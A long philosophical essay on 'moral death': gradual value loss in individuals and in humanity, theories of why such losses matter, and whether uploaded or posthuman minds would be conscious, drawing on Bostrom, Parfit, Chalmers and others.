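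This is good evidence that most people don't literally believe the kind man has died. It counts much less against the idea of moral death, which requires that something keeps existing and acting after the value is gone. Urminsky and Bartels describe how someone can say "I lost my grandmother a long time ago" and "I visited my grandmother today" without feeling any inconsistency. The first statement seems to be about losing what made her precious, even though she is still there to visit.

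These judgments are limited evidence even about moral death. People's own moral beliefs influence which changes they attribute to someone's true self, so the peasants might say the nobleman had died while his fellow landowners said he had come to his senses. Relatives can also judge only what they observe. If Ruth's last version remembered birthdays and consoled her friends but felt nothing, her family would probably report that she was the same person underneath.

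### A path that no one would have chosen

Ruth agreed to each step, but she may still have grounds for complaint. Four of her steps might go as follows.

1. Ruth is working on a hard mathematical problem, and loneliness distracts her in the evenings. She reduces her need for company.
2. She now sees her friends less, and what remains of her affection mostly takes the form of worry. She removes the worry.
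3. Her friends no longer mean much to her. She deletes her memories of them to make room for mathematics.
4. Mathematics is now all she cares about, and her feelings don't help with it. She removes them.

Each change makes sense to the Ruth who makes it, but the Ruth who began would have been horrified by the fourth.

Suppose that any version of Ruth would approve of becoming any later version up to five steps ahead, and no further. Then each of the hundred steps has the approval of the Ruth who takes it, but no single version of her approves of the whole path. The original Ruth would approve of becoming only the first five versions, and the fiftieth would stop at the fifty-fifth.

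Ruth's case differs from that of a smoker who ruins her lungs with cigarettes that each do very little harm. If the smoker's values stay the same, she can look back after forty years and regret the total damage, whereas Ruth's changes alter the person who would look back and regret them.

It doesn't follow that the original Ruth should have a veto. A six-year-old who plans to drive trains might be appalled to learn that she will enjoy tax law at forty, but nobody would conclude that growing up killed her. She knows too little about adult life to judge it well, and perhaps we know equally little about being posthuman.

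The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that this kind of ignorance can't always be removed in advance. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that teach us something we couldn't have learned without having them and also change what we care about. Becoming a parent is one of her examples. She also imagines that you could become a vampire, and that all your friends have already done so and warmly recommend it. You can't know what it is like until you try, and your friends may be enthusiastic only because becoming vampires changed what they value.

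Ruth could probably imagine each of her hundred steps fairly well, because each version of her differs so little from the last. Paul's problem arises when Ruth tries to assess the whole path, and she can approve every step without having done this. Paul suggests that we can still choose rationally by asking whether we want to discover what the new life is like. That curiosity may be a good reason to become a parent, or even a vampire, but not to take a step that removes all feeling, because no one would be left to discover anything.

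### Trusting someone to undo the change

In a footnote to his 2004 paper, Bostrom proposes "safety pacts", a precaution that resembles the nobleman's document. Before you modify yourself, you give agents you trust the power to reverse the modification if they believe it has changed you in a way you wouldn't have approved of beforehand. An upload could appoint a copy of itself, with authority to undo the changes within a fixed period if the copy judged them to be for the worse. Such pacts would still be needed even if copying were perfect, because Bostrom thinks growth, learning and new abilities can change a mind in ways that nobody foresees.

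How well a pact works depends on who oversees it. If Ruth makes a new copy before every step to judge only that step, the copies will approve all hundred, since each shares the outlook of the Ruth who wanted the change. A copy of the original Ruth, paused and woken only to judge, would object at the sixth step. But that copy might also object to wisdom it couldn't understand, just as the six-year-old would object to early nights. A sensible compromise might be to let the original copy question the new Ruth at length before deciding, though a much cleverer Ruth might talk it into anything.

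A reversal also does more harm the longer the overseer waits. After a week, it erases a week of the new Ruth's memories. After fifty years, it destroys someone with half a century of projects and friendships of her own, who may be begging the overseer to stop, whereas the nobleman's wife only had to refuse a signature. The fixed period in Bostrom's proposal makes this less likely, but it also protects less well against slow changes, whose harm may be visible only after the period ends.

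### Why a species is not a very large person

If everyone lived for thousands of years and changed as Ruth did, the moral death of the species would largely be the sum of many personal moral deaths. But a species can also lose its character through births and deaths. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace those that die. We can extend her comparison to an oak forest that becomes a pine forest because a pine grows wherever an oak falls. No oak turns into a pine, and every oak may live out its full span.

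Humanity could lose love or music in the same way. Suppose each generation is born with slightly less capacity for love than its parents had, until nobody has any. No individual would have lost a capacity they once had. Ruth's family could grieve for the woman they remembered, but the last generation would not remember anyone who was different.

We can't use Parfit's relations to determine whether the species has survived, because a great-granddaughter doesn't remember her great-grandmother's life or carry out her intentions, except by accident. Generations are connected in other ways, such as through upbringing, books and institutions. *‘Humanity’* discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which each generation starts from scratch, without knowing that any earlier one existed. Frick says the species would survive, but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. Yet everyone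 in his case might have a perfectly continuous life.

A safety pact doesn't transfer to a species either. When an overseer restores Ruth, it gives her back something she had and enforces an agreement she made. We could preserve some uploads from the first generation and let them oversee everyone born later, but the later generations would never have agreed to the pact. Giving them a capacity for love might do them a lot of good, but it wouldn't reverse anything that had happened to them.

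We need an account of what a species was supposed to keep before we can say when it has died morally. Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and tests the definition on four cases.

- A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population.
- A virus takes away everyone's ability to reason.
- Everyone lives a wretched life, for instance under a totalitarian world government.
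- Uploads or conscious machines replace humans and do everything that humans can do.

On her definition, humanity has ended in all four. In the first three, human beings are still alive, but what she thinks makes humanity valuable is gone. This fits the idea of moral death well. Her verdict on wretched lives is awkward, though, because it implies that if the government fell and people flourished again, humanity would have come back from extinction. It seems more natural to say that humanity survived and suffered terribly.

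Her verdict on uploads is more controversial. Bostrom would count them as a continuation of humanity, but she thinks it is no better for intelligent life to go on without humans than for humans to die out. She admits that anyone who insists on human bodies has to explain why they matter. Her suggestion, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is that it may not matter from the point of view of the universe which species thinks and makes art, but it can matter to *us*, because we feel kinship with our own kind. This reasonably explains why someone might not want strangers made of silicon to replace us. It is less convincing when the uploads are people we know. If Ruth's daughter still loved her after the upload, their kinship would seem to have survived the loss of Ruth's body.

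Reason could also disappear more slowly than it does with the virus, if each generation were born slightly less able to reason than the one before. Finneron-Burns's definition implies that humanity would eventually end in that case too, though no one could say in which generation. Anyone who thinks an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone would have trouble calling this decline a loss because, unlike the virus's victims, no one in it loses anything they had.

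## Whether a loss that kills no one can be a catastrophe

Suppose that love fades from humanity over thirty generations in the way just described, without hurting or killing anyone. The world would have lost something precious, but there would be no particular person to feel sorry for.

Whether a loss that kills no one is a catastrophe or merely a change depends on what makes an outcome bad. Philosophers have debated that mostly in relation to ordinary extinction, and much of the debate applies here too.

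### What the definitions leave open

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Like Bostrom's definition, this relies on the idea of potential, so it covers the fading of love only if we add an account of value. A loveless civilization could still fill the galaxy with observatories, so it would have lost almost none of its potential if that means the power to do things. But if potential means the power to do things worth doing, we have to know what is worth doing before we can tell whether anything has gone wrong.

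A definition that ignores value would be easier to apply, but it would miss a loss of value that kills no one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define human extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*, which we could check by counting people. But the count would be zero whether joyful uploads had replaced us or the world was in ruins, and it would stay in the billions even if love faded.

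Sienicki and Sienicki also treat two other outcomes as existential: the permanent loss of the capacity for civilization, and the permanent loss of human influence over the future. The loveless society has suffered neither, since it is rich, well organized and in charge of its own affairs. They acknowledge part of the problem when they write that anyone who thinks successors could preserve humanity's prospects would have to define continuity and revise the classification.

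The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks that who counts as "human" depends on our ethics (*Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, 2023). Someone who wants to conserve existing valuable things will naturally count only beings who resemble us in mind and body. Someone who cares about the values that govern the future won't mind if our descendants are very strange, "provided that they become alien for the right reasons". That person would ask whether we could endorse the changes that led from us to them, and would probably decide that humanity ended somewhere in the thirty generations.

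### Views on which a loss needs a victim

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Philosophers who write about extinction then fall into three groups.

- Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process. If the process involves no suffering and no early death, nothing bad has happened.
- Further-loss views hold that the state is bad as well, because of what will now never exist.
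- Pro-extinctionist views hold that the state is better than our continued existence, though most people who hold them oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

We can draw the same distinction between losing our value and having lost it. Torres, who mostly favors an equivalence view, thinks a violent extinction would be unimaginably terrible but sees nothing bad in one that happened because everyone freely chose not to have children. By the same reasoning, there is nothing bad about love fading, since the process hurts nobody.

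A common argument that such a loss can't be a catastrophe relies on the person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Suppose people have lost the capacity for love by the thirtieth generation. Any policy that protected love would also have changed who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations it would have produced entirely different people. The loveless people can't say they would have been better off under that policy, because they would never have existed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Nor is the loss worse for the loving people who would have lived in their place, since those people never exist.

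This argument proves more than most of its friends want. If each generation were born with slightly more pain, until life was no longer worth living, the same reasoning would show that nothing had gone wrong. Person-affecting theorists usually answer that a miserable life is bad for the person who lives it, while a happy life that never begins is bad for no one. But then an uninhabited society looks rather attractive. It contains no misery, and its missing joys don't count against it. (Mogensen has argued that the asymmetry doesn't support giving up on having children, so its defenders may have a way out.)

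Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar result from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can reasonably reject a principle only for personal reasons, meaning reasons that concern someone's well-being, rights or treatment. Finneron-Burns considers four things that might be wrong with extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize them. She argues that only the pain, death and trauma count as personal reasons for rejecting a principle.

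Impersonal values can still indirectly give someone grounds to reject a principle. In her example, a person who cares deeply about animals could reject a principle allowing cruelty if it prevented that person from living by those values. Similarly, a violinist could reject a rule that made her give up music to become more productive. But she couldn't object on these grounds to a world in which nobody wants to play three centuries after her death.

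Contractualism is a theory of wrongness, so it can't settle whether the loss would be bad. An asteroid strike can be bad without wronging anyone. Likewise, a contractualist could consistently regard the disappearance of music as a disaster for which no one is to blame.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019), Beard and Kaczmarek argue that Finneron-Burns dismisses possible people too quickly, because nothing in her theory rules out their having a claim to come into existence. If they are right, the loving people who never get to live may have a complaint. But every choice, including the choice to protect love, keeps countless possible people from existing, so it is hard to see how anyone could avoid wronging somebody.

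### Totalism and the lives that never happen

Totalists can count a loss as a catastrophe even if it has no victim, because they hold that one outcome is better than another just when it contains a greater sum of welfare, whoever the welfare belongs to. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with celibacy, but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

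The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years with a constant population and a life span of a century. Estimates that include digital people on computers across the universe go as high as $10^{58}$ lives. If such lives would be good, losing all of them is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

For a totalist who thinks welfare requires feeling, a society that stops feeling is as bad as one that stops existing, because both have zero welfare from then on. Totalists may find it harder to count the fading of love as a loss. If people without love enjoy other things just as much, a totalist who thinks welfare consists only of enjoyment has to say that nothing has been lost, because total welfare is unchanged.

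### Humanity's final value

Many people feel that something has been lost even if the sum hasn't changed. The philosopher Johann Frick's explanation is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, like a natural wonder, a great work of art or a culture. We regret the death of a language even if its speakers were no happier than the speakers of other languages. A person who responds properly to such value wants the valuable thing to last.

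Frick thinks we have reason to want a humanity that flourishes, not one that "grimly soldiers on". His view fits well with the idea of moral death, since what he wants to preserve could disappear while people remained. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler also thinks we have reason to extend the chain of generations under conditions in which people can flourish.

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that these views can't explain how much humanity's own value weighs. His objection is easiest to follow with some invented figures. Suppose that 1,000 more people will live. Some will have lives barely worth living, which we score as $+1$, and the rest will have lives barely not worth living, which we score as $-1$. If $g$ of the lives are good and humanity's final value is $H$ on the same scale, continuing is better than extinction when

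$$2g - 1000 + H > 0.$$

If only welfare matters, $H$ is zero and at least 501 lives have to be good for continuing to be better than extinction. Fanciullo asks what happens when 499 are good, so that total welfare is $-2$. If continuing is then no better than extinction, $H$ is at most 2, and humanity's final value is at most the difference between one barely good life and one barely bad one, which is far less than Frick had in mind. If continuing is still better, $H$ must be larger than 2, and Frick has to say how much larger. A value of 100 puts the break-even point at 450 good lives, and a value of 300 puts it at 350. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose among such values.

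Frick could reply that the two outcomes are only imprecisely equal. Parfit illustrated this idea with Einstein and Bach. Neither was the greater genius, but they weren't exactly equal either, because one more good paper from Einstein wouldn't have put him ahead. Perhaps a humanity with 450 good lives is neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Fanciullo answers that it must still become worse at some point, and that any choice of this point would be just as arbitrary.

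This seems too demanding. A woman who values both her work and her friends can't say exactly how many evenings with friends a promotion is worth, but nobody concludes that she doesn't value her friends. Fanciullo's own view faces a smaller version of the problem, since we can't decide whether a life is barely worth living without weighing its pains against its pleasures. But he is right that Frick hasn't said even roughly how much happiness we should give up to keep humanity going.

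### Unfinished business

Knutzen (2023) argues in *Unfinished Business* that an early end to humanity would also be regrettable because it would interrupt our progress. We took about a million years to get from one kind of stone tool to the next, but only about 250 to get from discovering cells to editing genes.

Knutzen's explanation depends on a distinction between two kinds of value. Perpetuation-value belongs to things worth continuing, such as friendship or, he suggests, art, which has no final goal. Progress-value belongs to projects with a goal worth reaching. His main example is science, which aims at a systematic understanding of nature. He compares it to a relay race lasting many lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the victory even though they die before anyone finishes.

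Knutzen argues that progress-value is distinct from welfare. He compares a long future in which culture stagnates with a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. Average welfare is the same in both, so the long future contains more total welfare, but the short one seems more meaningful. Feeding the hungry may matter more than exploring space, but on his view it gives us no reason to want humanity to continue, while the search for alien intelligence might give us one.

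This view may not favor the unfeeling society, even though its laboratories make discoveries every hour. Knutzen considers an objection to his own view. Imagine that people pass a light from one to another across a continent, making a beautiful pattern visible from space, but nobody is up there to see it and the participants get nothing out of it. That would be pointless, and progress might seem pointless in the same way if it does nobody any good. He answers that science is different because people take part in it, care about it and find meaning in it. Nobody does in the unfeeling society, so its discoveries look a lot like the chain of lights.

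Progress-value can also run out. Knutzen accepts that if humanity completed all its important projects, his argument would give no reason to regret its extinction. This limit doesn't defeat the argument, because he offers it as one explanation among several, but it matters for a civilization that has shrunk without stopping.

### Four futures compared

Applying these views to four futures shows how they differ. The standard of comparison is a full future, in which flourishing people use all the resources within reach. Over its whole history it contains 100 trillion lives, each with a welfare of 10, for a total of 1,000 trillion. These numbers and the ones in the table are invented.

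By assumption, nobody now alive suffers or loses anything in any of the futures. In the painless extinction, people simply stop having children. In the uninhabited society, unfeeling machines gradually take over from people who have chosen to be childless. In conscious drudgery, minds that do nothing but work fill the universe. There are twenty times as many minds as in the full future because each needs so few resources to run. In the last future, a minority lives splendidly on 1 percent of the resources, and unfeeling fitness-maximizers hold the rest.

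| Future | Total welfare (invented) | Totalism | Person-affecting and contractualist views | Humanity's final value | Unfinished business | Pro-extinctionism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | No lives: 0 | Everything lost | Nothing bad or wrong | Lost | Left unfinished | Better than going on |
| Uninhabited high-technology society | No conscious lives: 0 | Everything lost | Nothing bad or wrong | Lost, unless machines count as humanity | Unfinished, unless machines can understand nature | Better than going on |
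| Conscious drudgery | 2,000 trillion lives at 1: 2,000 | Twice as good as the full future | Nothing bad or wrong | Mostly lost | Mostly unfinished | Much worse than extinction |
| Flourishing minority with 1% of resources | 1 trillion lives at 10: 10 | 99% lost | Nothing bad or wrong | Kept | Can be finished | Worse than extinction |

The pro-extinctionist column follows the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it would be better "if there were no more people (and indeed no more conscious life)". Pro-extinctionists who want to save the biosphere would fill in the column differently, because they would welcome painless human extinction but would see no improvement if machines replaced us and covered the Earth in factories.

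Assigning zero to the uninhabited society assumes that only beings with feelings have welfare. Mogensen notes that many philosophers think moral status requires the capacity to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, but some think preferences could be enough without any experience. If preferences are enough, the machines' satisfied preferences might count for something, and the society isn't uninhabited in the morally relevant sense. A reader who finds this absurd has a strong reason to treat the second future like the first.

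The figure for drudgery is much less stable. If each worker's life is worth $-1$ instead of $1$, the total falls from 2,000 to $-2{,}000$, and the best future in the table becomes the worst. Person-affecting theorists would then call it bad too, because it would have many victims.

Some philosophers avoid counting the drudgery as good by using a critical level, under which a life adds value only if its welfare is above some positive number. With a critical level of 2, each worker counts as $1 - 2 = -1$, so the workers make the world worse although they are glad to be alive. Fanciullo rejects such views because they have what philosophers call sadistic implications. At a critical level of 2, 100 trillion tormented lives at $-5$ would total $-700$ (in trillions), which is better than the workers' $-2{,}000$.

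### Why the flourishing minority divides people most

Totalists, Frick and Knutzen all regret painless extinction, and probably the uninhabited society as well. Their opponents either require a victim or think existence itself is bad. But those who regret extinction disagree about the flourishing minority. Frick can say that humanity has survived in a flourishing state, which is what he wanted. Knutzen can say that a trillion people are more than enough to finish science. The totalist counts a total of 10 out of a possible 1,000, and has to say that this future is much closer to extinction than to success.

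Suppose we could either settle for the flourishing minority or press a button that gives a 2 percent chance of the full future and a 98 percent chance of painless extinction. Pressing the button has an expected value of $0.02 \times 1000 = 20$, twice that of the minority, so a totalist who maximizes expected value should press it. Most of us would think it insane to risk a trillion wonderful lives that we could otherwise be sure of.

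In his best-known remark about extinction, Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and would still have nearly all of future history ahead of them. A totalist could take comfort in those survivors but not in the flourishing minority, which can't rebuild because others hold the remaining 99 percent for good.

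People may also disagree because they use different baselines. A future with a trillion excellent lives, about ten times the number of humans who have ever been born, is a triumph compared with the past but a colossal waste compared with what might have been. Bostrom used the second baseline in 2004, when he called a shrinking share of resources a disaster. In ordinary speech, though, a catastrophe usually leaves things worse than they were. A family that inherits a comfortable house has not suffered a catastrophe, even if a lost will would have given them ninety-nine more.

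The totalist can fairly reply that this is only a point about a word, and that 990 units of value are missing whatever we call it. More importantly, though, someone who wants to prevent catastrophes has less reason to gamble with the minority's future if that future isn't a catastrophe.

### What most people find uniquely bad

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people share Parfit's judgment. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, questioned 2,507 people in three samples from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants thought we should prevent human extinction, but they did not judge it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which the survivors could recover.

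Participants were more likely to agree with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad when it happened to an animal species, when human extinction caused less direct harm, and when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences. They also found extinction uniquely bad when it meant giving up a utopian future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the death and suffering a catastrophe causes, not on what comes afterwards.

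The study is only indirect evidence of how people would react to moral death. A loss that kills nobody has none of the features that usually hold people's attention, so most of us might overlook it. But there would also be no deaths to distract us from the future we were giving up. If someone described that future vividly enough, many people who are unmoved by talk of humanity's potential might think losing it would be very bad.

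The concern for lost futures would be hard to dismiss as a peculiarity of utilitarians if ordinary people share it once they think about the long term, though people can be wrong about what is bad.

### Genocide and the duty to become posthuman

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods think the whole category is a mistake. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021), they object that Bostrom's definition makes a posthuman future an obligation rather than a possibility, because it counts staying human forever as an existential failure. They write that the idea of such an obligation "boggles the human mind".

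They don't accept that a plateau would be so terrible. They recall that Picasso is supposed to have remarked, on seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux, that we had invented nothing since. Nobody looks down on the painters for being stuck at a lower level. (Knutzen cites another version of the remark as a reason to think that art doesn't make progress.)

The best reply is that an outcome can be a loss without anyone having a duty to prevent it. The world would be worse if Mozart had never been born, but his parents had no obligation to conceive him. Mogensen allows for this by separating the question of which outcomes are better from the question of what we must do. Bostrom can't rely on this reply so easily, because he also proposed maxipok, a rule of thumb for action on which we should maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning one without existential disaster. Since he counts remaining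 human forever as such a disaster, following the rule would mean aiming for posthumanity. But someone can reject the rule and still fear an extinction of value, even if they would be happy for humans to stay as they are.

Schuster and Woods also object to what the definition leaves out. Bostrom's example of a local terminal risk is a genocide that annihilates a people. He writes that even the worst such disasters so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. In 2013 he published a graph of world population and pointed out that the Holocaust and two world wars scarcely register on it. Schuster and Woods find this callous. Drawing on Hannah Arendt, they add that people who commit genocide try to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the Earth. In their view, this fits Bostrom's own definition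 of a permanent limit on humanity's potential.

Bostrom's defenders can answer that "terminal" is the most severe degree of harm in his scheme, and that "local" describes how many people a disaster reaches, not how much they matter. He does call these events tragic for the people they affect. A doctor who classifies one disease as a pandemic and another as an outbreak isn't belittling the victims of the outbreak. This is a good defense of the classification but a weaker one of the remark about ripples, which goes beyond classifying and describes how things look from a point of view that no victim could occupy.

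The closest historical parallel to moral death also comes from the critics. They quote the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured the collapse of their ecosystems, forced relocation and "cultural disintegration". Some of these peoples survived but lost much of what gave their common life its value. Unlike the thirtieth generation without love, they knew what they had lost and who had taken it. Totalists, contractualists and people who hold person-affecting views can all condemn such a loss, but only some of them can condemn the painless one. Anyone unsure which theory is right therefore has a reason not to neglect the destruction of actual peoples in order to prevent a loss that nobody would feel.

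## Whether posthuman minds would be conscious, and how anyone could tell

Bostrom's uninhabited society is possible only if great intelligence can exist without phenomenal consciousness. If every mind intelligent enough to run an economy had to be conscious, competition might make posthumans dull or miserable, but it could not produce a society with no conscious beings.

Most writers on the subject think intelligence and consciousness can occur separately, at least in principle. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth says intelligence concerns what a system can do, while consciousness concerns whether being that system feels like anything. The two may still be connected in practice. A creature probably can't feel regret, for example, unless it can compare what it did with what it might have done. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues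 add in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) that the features many theories associate with consciousness overlap closely with those that general intelligence seems to need. If so, very capable posthumans may be better candidates for consciousness than simple ones. But the overlap doesn't guarantee that a particular kind of posthuman would feel anything, because that depends on what consciousness itself requires.

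### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists think anything with the right organization is conscious, whether its parts are neurons or silicon chips. A brain's organization is the number of parts it has, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on the earlier states of other parts and on signals from outside.

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for a view of this kind. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) He claims that any system with the same fine-grained organization as a conscious being has exactly the same experiences. He starts by supposing that this claim is false.

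1. Suppose there could be a silicon copy of your brain, called Robot, that works just as your brain does but feels nothing.
2. Surgeons could then turn you into a copy of Robot by replacing your neurons one at a time. Each chip does exactly what its neuron did, so your behavior never changes.
3. You are conscious at the start and unconscious at the end, so your consciousness must either vanish suddenly or fade.
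4. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron can abolish a whole world of experience. No known law of nature has a jump like that in it.
5. If it fades, someone halfway along, called Joe, has only faint experiences. At a basketball game he sees tepid pink and hears a distant rumble, but he sincerely describes bright red uniforms and a roaring crowd.
6. Joe is conscious and perfectly rational, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. This is very hard to believe.
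7. So your consciousness probably neither vanishes nor fades, and Robot is conscious after all.

Chalmers presents this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof. The philosopher John Searle had already described a more frightening version of step 5, in which you notice that you are going blind and want to cry out, but hear your own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in Joe could correspond to this panic, because his remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done if he had been enjoying the game.

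Another objection is that some people are badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with blindness denial can't see but insist that they can. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is damaged, while Joe's is intact. The philosopher Ned Block thinks this begs the question, because if Joe's experience has faded and he can't tell, his introspection is failing even if each chip works properly.

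Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, tries to avoid both the sudden and the gradual option. He suggests that a vivid experience may simply be a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain, in the way that water is H₂O. As chips replace neurons, it becomes less and less clear that the pattern still counts as *brain* activity, though the pattern itself doesn't weaken. Joe therefore never sees tepid pink. Partway through, there is no fact about whether he has the original bright experience or none at all, so he is never definitely conscious and definitely mistaken. Mogensen acknowledges that this requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find unintelligible. It also requires experience to involve the brain as a whole, which he considers the weakest part of his reply. I find it about as strange that there could be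 no fact about whether Joe is enjoying the game as that Joe could be wrong about it, so I think the fading qualia argument still holds, with somewhat less force.

The fading argument leaves open whether Robot's experiences would be like ours. Suppose Robot sees blue where you see red. Chalmers divides the replacement into ten stages and points out that you can't get from red to blue in ten steps too small to notice, so replacing some tenth of the brain must make a noticeable difference. Imagine that surgeons fit a silicon version of that tenth next to the original, with a switch between them. Each time someone flips the switch, the apple on your desk changes color "before your eyes" without your noticing.

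Chalmers's dancing qualia argument relies on his view that it would be absurd for a person's experience to switch back and forth without the person noticing. Schwitzgebel (2010) disagrees in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, arguing that introspection could easily miss a real change if the signals reaching the front of the brain stayed exactly the same. Chalmers originally considered this argument stronger than his fading qualia argument, but according to Mogensen he now prefers the latter.

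Even if Chalmers is right, his conclusion covers only systems that keep the organization of a conscious brain. An upload that starts as an exact copy might qualify, but the mindless outsourcers don't, because they change their organization every time they replace one of their own faculties with a hired one. So the argument gives us some reason to think that people could survive uploading with their feelings intact, but we can't use it to determine whether their much-altered descendants would feel anything.

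### Why an upload is a harder case than a silicon brain

Robot has a separate chip for every neuron, wired together as the neurons were. An upload on an ordinary computer is a program, and a processor works out the state of one simulated neuron after another. Chalmers tries to close this gap with a further series of cases. Replace each neuron with a tiny person who does the neuron's job, then let these people double up on their tasks and keep written records, until one person does all the work. If the pattern of cause and effect survives, even among marks on paper, Chalmers thinks the experiences survive too. (The one busy person doesn't have them, any more than a single neuron has yours.)

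Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, contradicts this view. According to IIT, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts influence one another as a single whole. The theory measures this with a quantity called phi. If we could cut a network in two without changing how its parts affect one another, the network as a whole would have a phi of zero. In an ordinary computer, the parts that physically affect one another are transistors, and each is connected to only a few others, whatever program is running. IIT's proponents conclude that even a perfect emulation of a human brain on such a machine would have almost no consciousness.

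IIT could still be compatible with Chalmers's conclusion about Robot, provided the chips physically affect one another as the neurons did. It conflicts with his view once each tiny person does the work of more than one neuron. If IIT is true, a civilization's minds could stop being conscious when moved to cheaper hardware, even if they functioned as before.

Seth is doubtful much earlier in the series. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them are. He points out that simulating something usually doesn't produce it. For example, nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates the weather. A simulated brain would be conscious for certain only if consciousness were a kind of computation. This objection holds even if a computer could calculate everything in nature, including human minds, as Hutter (2012) assumes in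 *Can Intelligence Explode?*

Seth also doubts that anyone could build the chips in Chalmers's story. He draws on the philosopher Rosa Cao, who notes that neurons communicate partly through nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some neurons apparently fire to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals. A chip has no such chemicals to get rid of, so it isn't obvious what copying the neuron's function would mean. Chalmers answers that his principle concerns only what would be true of a silicon duplicate *if* there were one. That is correct, but it doesn't assure someone about to upload that the result would be such a duplicate.

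Seth argues that experience arises from the processes that keep an organism alive. On his account, the brain constantly predicts the state of the body to regulate it, and feelings such as hunger and fear are part of that regulation. Living cells also continually rebuild themselves, while a computer doesn't produce its own parts. He thinks conscious machines are unlikely on present trajectories but would become more plausible if machines became more like brains or living things, which needn't be made of carbon.

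Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, argues that the surprising abilities of very simple systems, and of hybrids between evolved and engineered material, make it unlikely that we can set convincing limits on what a conscious system could be made of. These objections to Seth's view suggest that a posthuman could have much of what he considers important without being an animal, though they don't show that uploads would be conscious.

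Illusionists, most famously the philosopher Daniel Dennett, think all these views address the wrong question. They deny that phenomenal consciousness exists, if that means a private, indescribable quality over and above what the brain does. They think brains merely represent themselves as having it. They accept that people are in pain, but think being in pain consists of things like the way an injury seizes our attention and makes us desperate for relief. On this view, the question is whether posthumans would have processes like these, and whether they would be under the same illusion about them as we are.

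The four views give different answers about three kinds of posthuman.

| View | A brain of silicon neurons | An upload on an ordinary computer | A network of hired modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Conscious, if the organization is the same | Conscious, if the organization is the same | Depends on how the modules work together |
| Integrated information theory | Conscious, if the chips physically affect one another as neurons do | Hardly conscious at all | Depends on the hardware |
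| Biological naturalism | Unlikely to be conscious, unless it is in some sense alive | Unlikely to be conscious | Unlikely to be conscious |
| Illusionism | Has pains and illusions like ours | Has pains and illusions like ours | Depends on which of our processes it keeps |

Someone who isn't sure which view is right can average the views' answers, weighting each by how likely the view is to be true. Suppose two people set illusionism aside and think an exact upload would certainly be conscious if functionalism is true and certainly not otherwise. If one of them gives functionalism a 60 percent chance of being true, that person should give the upload the same chance of being conscious. If the other agrees with Seth and gives functionalism 10 percent, that person should give the upload 10 percent, even though they agree about every fact about the upload.

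Chandaria and colleagues built a much more careful model of this kind and applied it to today's language models. The probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the result is to the assumptions and isn't an empirical estimate.

### A contest between two theories

Experiments could in principle show how much weight to give each theory of consciousness, but there are many to test. According to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, a 2022 review listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and a broader count two years later found more than 200.

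*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the most ambitious attempt so far. It compares IIT with global workspace theory, which holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it to many specialized systems at once. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analyzed the data.

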